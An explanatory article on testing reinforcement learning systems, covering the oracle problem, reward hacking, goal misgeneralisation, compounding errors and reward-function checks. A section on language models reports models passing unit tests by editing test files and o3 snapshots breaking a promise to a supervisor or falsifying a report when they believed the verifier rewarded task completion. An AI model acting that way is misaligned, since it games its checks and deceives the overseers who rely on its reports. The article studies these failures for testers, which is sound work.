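# Why reinforcement learning systems are hard to test

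## Reinforcement learning and what a test of it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that rates the outcome, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Engineers use the method to control robots and vehicles, and AI companies use it to train language models. The developers specify what earns reward, but not what the program should do in each situation. This lets the program find solutions that its developers did not know, but it also makes the program hard to test. A tester normally compares what a program did with what it should have done, and with reinforcement learning the tester often doesn't know what the program should have done.

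### One step of the loop

In a self-driving car following a slow truck on a two-lane road, the *agent* is the part of the system that observes the situation and chooses an action. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, including the truck, the road, the oncoming traffic, and the car's own engine and brakes. The engine and brakes count because the agent can send them commands but cannot change how they respond. During training, the environment is usually a simulator.

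At each time step, the agent observes the current *state* (the car's position, the speeds, the gap in the oncoming lane) and picks an *action*, such as pulling out to overtake. The environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number computed by a rule called the *reward function*. This repeats until the car arrives or crashes. One run from a starting state to an end state is an *episode*. The recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*, and the total reward of the episode is the *return*.

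The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) surveys systems in which the policy is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training changes the numbers inside the network, called weights, so a tester who inspects the finished policy finds only these numbers and no line of code that states, for example, when to overtake.

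### The best possible policy

Researchers usually formalise such a task as a *Markov decision process*. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by six components: a set of states *S*, a set of possible starting states *S*₀, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of reaching state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*, a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. The assumption fails if the car's description of the state leaves out a motorcycle that disappeared behind the truck two seconds ago.

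The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The discounted return of an episode is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

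An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return, "expected" because chance plays a part in what the environment does. Write *V\**(*s*) for the expected return of an agent that starts in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the equation that these values satisfy, known as the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big)$$

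In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, for whichever action makes that total largest. The equation covers only one step, yet it accounts for the whole future because the next state's value already includes all later rewards. The optimal values are unique, but there can be more than one optimal policy because two actions can tie.

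Some invented numbers for the car show how this works. Suppose the car earns 1 for each step behind the truck, 2 for each step on the open road beyond it, and 0 for the one step it spends overtaking. An overtake succeeds with probability 0.99. Otherwise the car collides, which costs 100 on the next step and ends the episode. The road goes on forever and γ is 0.9. Following the truck forever is then worth 10, and the open road is worth 20. Overtaking is worth 0 + 0.9 × (0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100), or 16.92. The optimal policy overtakes, although overtaking earns less than following on the step where the agent chooses it. Changing any one of the numbers can reverse the answer:

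| Setting | Value of following | Value of overtaking | Optimal action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 10 | 16.92 | overtake |
| Overtakes succeed with probability 0.9 | 10 | 7.2 | follow |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 2 | 1.48 | follow |
| A collision costs 1,000 | 10 | 8.82 | follow |

So a policy is optimal only for a particular reward function, discount factor and environment. In the first row, the optimal policy crashes on one overtake in a hundred.

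### What a test consists of

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey that drew on 694 publications, describes testing as stimulating a system and observing its response. Stimuli include resets and sensor readings, and observations include outputs, running time and power use. A test also needs a *test oracle*, which is whatever decides if the observed result is right. For a program that squares its input, the oracle only has to check that an input of *i* gives an output of *i*².

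*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the same parts for tests of policies. The input is a starting state and a key, a number (usually called a *random seed*) that fixes every random choice the simulator will make. To execute the test, the tester runs the policy from that state and records the trajectory. The oracle is a function that takes the trajectory and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure.

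Fixing the key makes the test repeatable, which a tester needs in order to investigate a failure, but a pass then covers only one set of random outcomes. With the original numbers, the car would overtake cleanly under about 99 keys in 100. The method also makes the policy deterministic by always taking the most probable action. If the deployed agent instead picks actions at random according to their probabilities, the tester has examined a slightly different policy from the one in use.

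Some oracles are easy to write. *Gimitest* (2026) gives the example of a spaceship that starts at high altitude with limited fuel, where the oracle checks that the ship lands without crashing or running out. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing the best way to land, but the rule also passes a ship that wanders and lands with almost no fuel left. According to He and colleagues, current methods for testing reinforcement learning concentrate on catastrophic failures and largely overlook inefficient behavior, such as a robot arm using more energy than its task needs. They add that poor decisions can become safety problems, as when a delivery robot keeps choosing congested routes and so runs a higher risk of an accident or a flat battery. To detect inefficiency, an oracle needs some standard for how well the task could have been done.

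### The oracle problem

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the general difficulty in 1982 in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if the correct output could be worked out in theory but would take too much effort in practice. One class she identified is programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know. A reinforcement learning system fits that description fairly well.

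Barr and colleagues define the "test oracle problem" as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. They define *ground truth* as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and they judge real oracles against it. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. As a test of good flying, the spaceship rule is complete but not sound, because it accepts every excellent landing but also many clumsy ones.

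Reinforcement learning is usually contrasted with supervised learning, where developers train a model on examples that carry the expected answer. The *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of images labelled "dog" or "cat". If the model outputs "cat" for a picture of a dog, it has made an error, whatever happens afterwards. Because every picture has a label, the tester can repeat the comparison over thousands of pictures and report an error rate, although the labels are sometimes wrong.

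The decision to overtake has no label. Whether it is right depends on the oncoming traffic over the next several seconds, how the truck driver reacts, and what the agent itself does later. Pulling out may be right if the agent then completes the manoeuvre briskly, but wrong if it hesitates halfway. The outcome doesn't show whether the decision was right either. In the first row of the table, overtaking is the best decision but still ends in a collision one time in a hundred. In the second row, it is a mistake but goes well nine times out of ten. Mazouni and colleagues observe that most work on verifying neural networks concerns single calls to a network, as in image classification, and so leaves out the sequence of decisions that a policy makes.

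In principle, testers could get the missing label by solving the Bellman equation, because the optimal values show the best action in every state. This took one line of arithmetic for the toy road because it had only a handful of states and every probability was known. He and colleagues write that in the complex environments where people apply reinforcement learning, the optimal solution is either unknown or analytically intractable. Testers can compute or bound it for only some tasks. Experts could judge the runs by eye instead, but He and colleagues consider this too slow and too demanding of expertise for the range of scenarios an agent meets.

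Knowing the optimum would not be enough to test a system, since the optimum depends on the reward function, which may itself be wrong. He and colleagues take the reward function as their reference and explicitly treat its design as a separate research problem. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the design of the reward function still has to be addressed.

### Three things to examine

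A tester can examine three things: the reward function and environment, which together define the task; the training program, which runs the loop and updates the policy; and the trained policy, which the developers deploy. A fault in any of them shows up in the agent's behaviour, so it is easy to blame the wrong one.

A fault in the reward function can look like a badly trained policy. With a collision penalty of 100, a policy that crashes the car on one overtake in a hundred is already optimal, so more training would only reinforce it. The fault is in the penalty, which would have to exceed roughly 869 to make following the truck the better choice. An inaccurate simulator could produce much the same symptom. If overtakes succeed 99% of the time in simulation but 90% of the time on the road, the agent has learned the right policy for the simulator rather than for the road. *Reward hacking*,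 in which an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the designer's intention, can also look like poor training.

A bug in the training program can look like a bad reward function. Suppose overtakes succeed only 90% of the time, both in reality and in the simulator, so the car should follow instead of overtaking. But the code drops the last reward of every episode. The collision penalty always arrives last, so it never reaches the learning step. Overtaking then appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 20, or 16.2, and the car learns to overtake. Anyone watching it would guess that the penalty was too small. They might raise it from 100 to 1,000, retrain, and find that nothing had changed, which would be a good reason to check the code.

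One bad policy can also make a sound training program look broken. Suppose the code is correct and the success rate is 99%, as in the original example. The agent's first few attempts at overtaking happen to end in collisions, so it stops trying and follows trucks forever. It gets a return of 10 when 16.92 was available, and the difference, 6.92, is the policy's *regret*. The return stops improving early in training, much as it would if the update step had a bug. Running the same program with other random seeds would produce policies that overtake. It is debatable whether a program that fails on an occasional seed is itself faulty, but the developers can discard this policy and train another instead of fixing a bug.

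### What professional guidance offers

Testers will find little official advice on any of this. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which runs a certification scheme for software testers, bases its AI testing certificate on a syllabus by Dussa-Zieger and colleagues. Version 2.0, published in April 2026, is 93 pages long, and its introduction to machine learning covers reinforcement learning in one paragraph. That paragraph describes how the agent learns from experience rather than from a dataset, and lists three challenges: setting up the environment, designing the reward function and selecting the best strategy. The glossary has entries for "reward function" and "reward hacking".

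Elsewhere Dussa-Zieger and colleagues use reinforcement learning as their example of an adaptive system, whose behaviour can change after deployment. They call "locked" systems far easier to test because the expected results stay the same. Reinforcement learning fits the adaptive category when an agent keeps learning in use, but developers can also freeze a policy after training, which makes it a locked system. Testers still have no expected result for the decision to overtake. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues' advice on the oracle problem partly applies here. They suggest agreed tolerances, such as a maximum stopping distance for an autonomous car, along with expert opinion, comparisons between systems, and a second model that stands in for the missing oracle. They do not mention reward or return in any of these suggestions.

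The other main document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TS 42119-2), an international technical specification published in November 2025. It explains how to apply an existing series of software testing standards to AI systems in general. Testers identify a system's risks, rank them, and choose tests to match, a procedure that works as well for reinforcement learning as for anything else. The specification also adds data quality testing and model testing to the usual levels of testing. In reinforcement learning, model testing clearly corresponds to testing the trained policy. Data quality testing fits less well, because an agent that learns by acting generates its own data, and the nearest equivalent would be to examine the environment and the reward function.

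The ISO/IEC vocabulary also favours supervised learning. Its 46 defined terms include "label", "ground truth" and "supervised machine learning", but not "reinforcement learning", "reward" or "policy". It defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled input data. Unlike a photograph of a dog, a decision to overtake a truck has no such value.

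## How training produces behaviour nobody specified

Behaviour is *emergent* when training produced it and neither the code nor the requirements describe it. At least four mechanisms can lead to it. Training favours any behaviour that earns reward, whether or not the designer intended it. A policy's own actions determine which situations it meets. Small errors can compound over a long run. And when several agents learn at once, each keeps changing the task for the others.

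### Optimisation finds any behaviour that pays

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor of four cells: start, pad, middle and goal. It moves one cell per step. The designer wants a parcel delivered to the goal, so the robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching it, which ends the episode. The designer also adds a reward of 1 each time the robot enters the pad, to encourage it to set off in the right direction.

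A robot that delivers enters the pad on its first step, the middle on its second and the goal on its third. If the first reward counts in full, its return is

$$G_{\text{deliver}} = 1 + 10\gamma^2$$

The robot could also step onto the pad, step off again and repeat this forever. It then earns 1 on every second step:

$$G_{\text{loop}} = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Which behaviour is optimal depends on the discount factor:

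| Discount factor γ | Return from delivering | Return from looping | Optimal behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9.10 | 5.26 | deliver |
| about 0.949 (γ² = 0.9) | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 0.95 | 10.03 | 10.26 | loop |

An extra visit to the pad earns a reward of 1 but delays the delivery by two steps. At γ = 0.9, that delay cuts the value of the delivery reward from 10 to 8.1, so the robot would lose 1.9 to gain 1. At γ = 0.95, the delay cuts it only to about 9.03, a loss of slightly less than 1, so the extra visit is worth making. Once back on the pad, the robot faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it never delivers.

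The code has no bugs. The simulator moves the robot correctly, the reward function gives the amounts the designer chose, and the training program finds the optimal policy. A developer could break a working robot by raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95, which looks like a routine adjustment. The reward totals wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the tester stops each run after 100 steps and adds up the rewards without discounting, looping scores 50 and delivering scores 11. Checking whether the parcel arrived would expose the loop at once, and rewarding the pad only once would remove it, but both require someone to notice that the reward doesn't match the goal.

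### Reward hacking

The loop is an example of reward hacking, because the robot keeps collecting reward and never delivers the parcel. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the *proxy* reward, which training uses, from the *true* reward, which measures what the designer wants. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

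The corridor reward fails this test at γ = 0.95, where switching from delivery to the loop raises the proxy return and ends all deliveries. It also fails at γ = 0.9, even though the optimal policy for that value is to deliver. A robot that waits at the start for six steps and then delivers gets a return of 4.84, while a robot that loops gets 5.26. Training could therefore move from the slow delivery to the loop and get stuck there. So a reward function with the right optimal policy can still lead an imperfect training run to the wrong behaviour.

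A proxy reward is unhackable if no change in policy raises its expected return while lowering that of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a very strong condition. If the policy may choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and when two such functions increase in different directions, some change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, and training may never produce it. Unhackable proxies also exist when the choice is limited to a finite set of policies.

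*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is easier to apply, which measures reward hacking against a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. A policy optimised for speed is hacking the reward if it gets a lower true reward than the human drivers do. A tester can apply this definition without knowing the best possible policy, but still needs a way to measure the true reward.

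*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases in which machine learning systems surprised the researchers who built or studied them. Its reward-hacking cases fall into two groups. In one, the agent earns a flawed reward without doing what the developers intended, like a cleaning robot that reduces visible clutter by pushing things under tables. In the other, the agent breaks a constraint that the developers thought the environment imposed. Testers can use this distinction to decide whether to suspect the reward function or the simulator.

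Rates of reward hacking are hard to compare for a similar reason. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, warns against combining different mechanisms into one rate. It cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. This suggests reinforcement learning increased the tendency, but it is only one comparison in one family of models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts a set of small grid environments for language models, describes reward hacking as a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models. The theorem supports this view, though it cannot predict how often reward hacking will occur.

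### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Training can produce the wrong behaviour even when the reward function is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

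Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but gets little reward because it appears to pursue a different objective. An agent that fell into pits in the new levels would instead have lost capability. It can be hard to identify the objective because several can explain the same run. The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right. To find out, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through in all 114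 cases where it reached the wall.

They also looked at the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward. It gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so inspecting the critic would have misled a tester about where the agent was going.

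The 100,000 training levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. This fix is easy for someone who already knows which feature to vary. In a less artificial task, the developers might not know that two features always appeared together in training.

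*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. For testing, it is better to keep the two separate. A looping robot scores well on the reward function, so testers cannot detect the fault from its return. They can detect the CoinRun agent's fault this way, because it scores badly once the coin moves, provided that they think of moving the coin.

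### The policy determines which states it meets

An image classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat doesn't affect which picture it sees next, but a policy's action helps determine the next state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that this dependence breaks the standard machine learning assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. They studied *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, but the point holds for any policy that takes a sequence of actions.

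A test set built from recorded runs can miss situations that only a retrained policy reaches. Suppose the first version of a self-driving car always follows trucks, and a tester saves 10,000 situations from its drives. The developers then retrain the car, and the new policy overtakes trucks. The tester can use the saved situations to check whether the new policy pulls out at a sensible moment, but none of them has the car alongside a truck with traffic approaching, because the old policy never went there. The new policy could pass on all 10,000 and still handle that situation badly.

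Testers can run a new driving policy from a set of starting states instead of checking a single action in each recorded state. This solves part of the problem, because if the policy steers the car into the oncoming lane, the test will include that situation. But if the starting states also came from the old policy's drives, they may leave out the situations in which the new policy has trouble. Each retraining can change which states the policy reaches, so a test set that covered the last version well may cover the next one poorly.

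### Small errors compound

A classifier with an error rate of 1% makes about one mistake in a hundred pictures. A policy with the same error rate can do much worse over a hundred steps, because a mistake can take it into states where it makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell worked out how much worse for imitation learning. Let *T* be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy π differs from the expert policy π\*, averaged over the states that the *expert* meets. If *J* is the expected total cost of a run, then

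$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound *T*²ε contains *T* squared because the policy can go wrong at any of *T* steps, and one mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the extra cost can reach 100, the maximum possible over 100 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes this ceiling by giving the bound as the smaller of *T* and *T*²ε.

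Three invented policies show how much the error rate leaves open. Each disagrees with the expert in 1% of the expert's states, and the expert's own cost is zero:

| Where the errors occur | After an error | Expected cost over 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| equally likely at every step | the policy recovers at once | 1 |
| equally likely at every step | every remaining step costs 1 | about 37 |
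| always at the first step, never later | every remaining step costs 1 | 100 |

The policy in the last row gets 99 of the expert's 100 states right, but every run fails because every run begins in the one state the policy gets wrong.

How far errors compound depends on whether the policy can recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that the quadratic bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost does grow quadratically in some problems. They also show that if one wrong action adds at most *u* to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost over *T* steps is at most *uT*ε, where ε must be the error rate in the states that the learned policy itself reaches. With *u* = 3, 100 steps and the same 1% error rate, this bound is 3, compared with 100 for the quadratic bound.

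Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that even a policy that learns only from recordings can avoid a shortfall that grows quadratically with the length of the run. They proved that its shortfall relative to the expert grows at most linearly if the expert is deterministic, the policy applies the same learned rule at every step, and the training loss is suitable. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert did not get worse as runs got longer, after they adjusted the rewards for length.

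These theorems do not apply directly to reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on the states its own actions produce and so can learn to recover from its mistakes. But the same measurement problem remains, because a tester who finds that a policy chooses well in 99% of recorded states still doesn't know whether it fails in one run out of a hundred or in all of them.

### Agents that learn together change each other's task

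In the examples so far, the environment stayed the same while the agent learned. When the environment includes other learning agents, the best response to them changes as they improve. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) studied this at OpenAI in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, using a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40%.

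After that preparation phase, the hiders earned 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for going too far outside the play area. No reward mentioned boxes or ramps, yet the agents went through six phases:

| Phase | What the agents learned | When it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running and chasing | hiders run away and seekers chase them | at first |
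| Fort building | hiders lock boxes together as a shelter | after about 25 million episodes |
| Ramp use | seekers climb over the walls with a ramp | about 75 million episodes later |
| Ramp defence | hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area | about 10 million episodes later |
| Box surfing | seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | after 380 million episodes in total |
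| Surf defence | hiders lock all the boxes before building | in response to surfing |

Each new strategy removed the advantage of the one before it. A seeker policy that did well against hiders in the open did poorly once the hiders built forts. A test result for one of these agents therefore depends on the opponents in the test, and it can go out of date without any change to the agent's code or weights.

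Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last phase, and box surfing surprised them. The simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were standing on the ground, so an agent on top of a box could grab the box and move with it. They count this simulator behaviour among the small inaccuracies that their agents exploited. Some hiders also left the play area, using boxes as shields.

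Some 270 million episodes passed between ramp defence and box surfing, so a team that stopped training halfway through that period would have had good reason to think that the agents' behaviour had stopped changing. A smaller trial run might not have revealed the later behaviour either. When Baker and colleagues used much smaller batches of experience for each update, training never converged, and when they reduced the random variation in the environment, fewer of the phases appeared.

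The researchers also could not follow these changes through the reward alone. In a contest, a flat reward can mean that both sides are improving equally or that neither is improving. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked, but they chose those measurements for a game whose strategies they could watch.

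### Language models and what gets rewarded

AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks such as programming, where a *verifier* checks the model's output and issues the reward. A verifier may be a set of unit tests, which a model can pass by editing the test file. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when such tricks are rewarded. According to a summary by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. A loophole in a programming task can therefore affect behaviour that no programming test examines. Højmark and colleagues add that changing the training prompts to conflict less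 with what the verifier rewards can reduce the effect but does not reliably prevent it.

Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, asked whether a model does what its developers want or whatever it believes the verifier rewards. They call the latter *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking because a model could learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without generally trying to do what the verifier rewards. As long as the verifier rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

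The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a verifier that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what the verifier rewarded and what the leadership wanted, never how a model had behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. Any difference in the copies' behaviour would show whether the model followed the verifier or the leadership.

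In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its programming task only by using it. The researchers compared an early and a late snapshot from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, in a version without safety training:

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing that the verifier rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the verifier rewards honesty |
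| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later snapshot was honest in 91% of runs when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and in 13% when it believed the opposite. A tester who saw only the first figure would have thought it more honest than the earlier snapshot. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

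Applying the same method to harmless matters of programming style gave some evidence that the late snapshot was not simply better at absorbing the documents. Across 14 evaluations and four snapshots, the models increasingly sided with the verifier when its preference conflicted with someone else's. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations and found none adequate.

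They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they hacked their unit tests. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the verifier's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the reward-hacking training. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, which suggests that the training had taught them something broader than those tricks.

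The evidence is limited because the rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, most of the tasks were short, and the snapshots lacked the safety training that would normally follow. The method also took a lot of adjustment to work, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model could mean either that there was none or that the documents had failed to change the model's beliefs. Still, the late snapshot illustrates why a tester cannot assume that good behaviour under observation will continue without it.

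### Whether "emergent" only means "surprising"

The objection that "emergent" describes the observer and not the system has some merit. Box surfing follows from a movement rule that Baker and colleagues wrote, and the loop in the corridor will not surprise anyone who has done the arithmetic. Surprise also wears off. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked so odd that players thought the operator might have made a mistake, as AlphaGo's developer David Silver recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players now study it.

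Emergence can be defined without mentioning surprise, as behaviour that neither the code nor the requirements specify. But this definition covers nearly everything a trained policy does, including the good driving the developers hoped for, so the sceptic is right that the word is not much use for picking out faults.

The testing problem doesn't depend on the word, though. Langosco and colleagues were hardly surprised when their CoinRun agent failed, since they had designed the levels to make it fail, but the agent would still have passed any number of tests on ordinary levels. The code, the reward function and the random seeds may determine in principle what training will produce. That is enough to predict the result in the corridor, which has only four cells, but it is little help if the only practical way to find out is to run 380 million episodes.

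Experience with earlier failures makes later ones easier to foresee, but even a leading developer has failed to foresee some. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long-running tasks that the company had released to a limited group of its staff. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and then built new evaluations from those failures.

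Someone who sees a new behaviour still has to decide whether it is a fault. AlphaGo's move looked like a mistake but was excellent. Box surfing looks ingenious, but a robot trained in that simulator would have learned to rely on something impossible in a real building.

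## Checking a hand-written reward function

Testers can examine a reward function before training. The function gives a number for every step, so a tester can write out a trajectory by hand, add up its rewards and see whether the total makes sense. This usually takes far less time and compute than training a policy to find out what the reward encourages.

### Comparing returns with a person's ranking

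The simplest check is to compare the returns of two trajectories, one of which a person clearly prefers. If the worse trajectory gets the higher return, the reward function is faulty.

OpenAI ran into this fault in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write that they had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players. A tester could have found the fault by comparing the scores from recordings of the lagoon and an ordinary race, but before training nobody had a recording of the lagoon, so the tester would have had to imagine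 what the agent did there.

It helps to ask what the agent could do over and over. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward function rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise moving away from it (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

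A tester could have caught this on paper, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 for progress. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer to the goal and 60 metres back, so it earns about 60. After 17 laps, the agent has earned about 1,020 and is no nearer the goal.

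Once a trained policy exists, the tester can use its actual runs instead of imagining a bad trajectory. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests taking a run that contains undesirable behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and computing the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour; if the edited run does, the problem is more likely to be in the training.

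### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues put together eight such checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They tried to reconstruct the whole reward function for ten of these, usually by writing to the researchers. Nine of the ten had enough detail to compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to the car that crashes.

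Knox and colleagues left discounting out of these calculations, although nearly all the publications used it in training. Including it would probably not improve the results for the seven, because the crash comes after the rewards for progress, so discounting shrinks the crash penalty more than it shrinks those rewards.

A reward function that prefers parking to a certain crash may still tolerate far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues ask how likely a successful trip must be before the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If *G* is the return and *p* the probability of success, the indifference point satisfies

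$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash halfway earns −50. Then *p* is 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long, the car covers 55 kilometres per crash, counting the half-finished trip. A car that crashes this often still earns as much reward on average as one that stays parked.

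The same calculation works for the car stuck behind a truck. With a collision penalty of 100, the reward function favours overtaking if fewer than about 7.4% of overtakes end in a collision. A designer who would reject that collision rate might still have approved the penalty, because 100 looks large next to rewards of 1 and 2.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that would still have been acceptable under even the strictest of the nine published reward functions. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

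One defence of small crash penalties is that an untrained agent crashes so often that a realistic penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they point out that the right training penalty then depends on how well the agent currently drives, while the definition of good driving should not. They suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The tester can then check the final reward function, which is fixed.

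| What the tester looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
| --- | --- |
| Bonuses for how to behave rather than for outcomes | 13 of 19 publications clearly had them |
| A worse trajectory with a higher return | 7 of 9 reward functions preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | all 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
| A loophole that a trained policy exploits | no catastrophic ones, but one car kept to the track centre at the expense of its racing line |
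| A missing outcome, such as passenger comfort | no count |
| Two terms that measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | no count |
| Tuning by trial and error | all 8 groups that described their process |
| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 publications omitted something |

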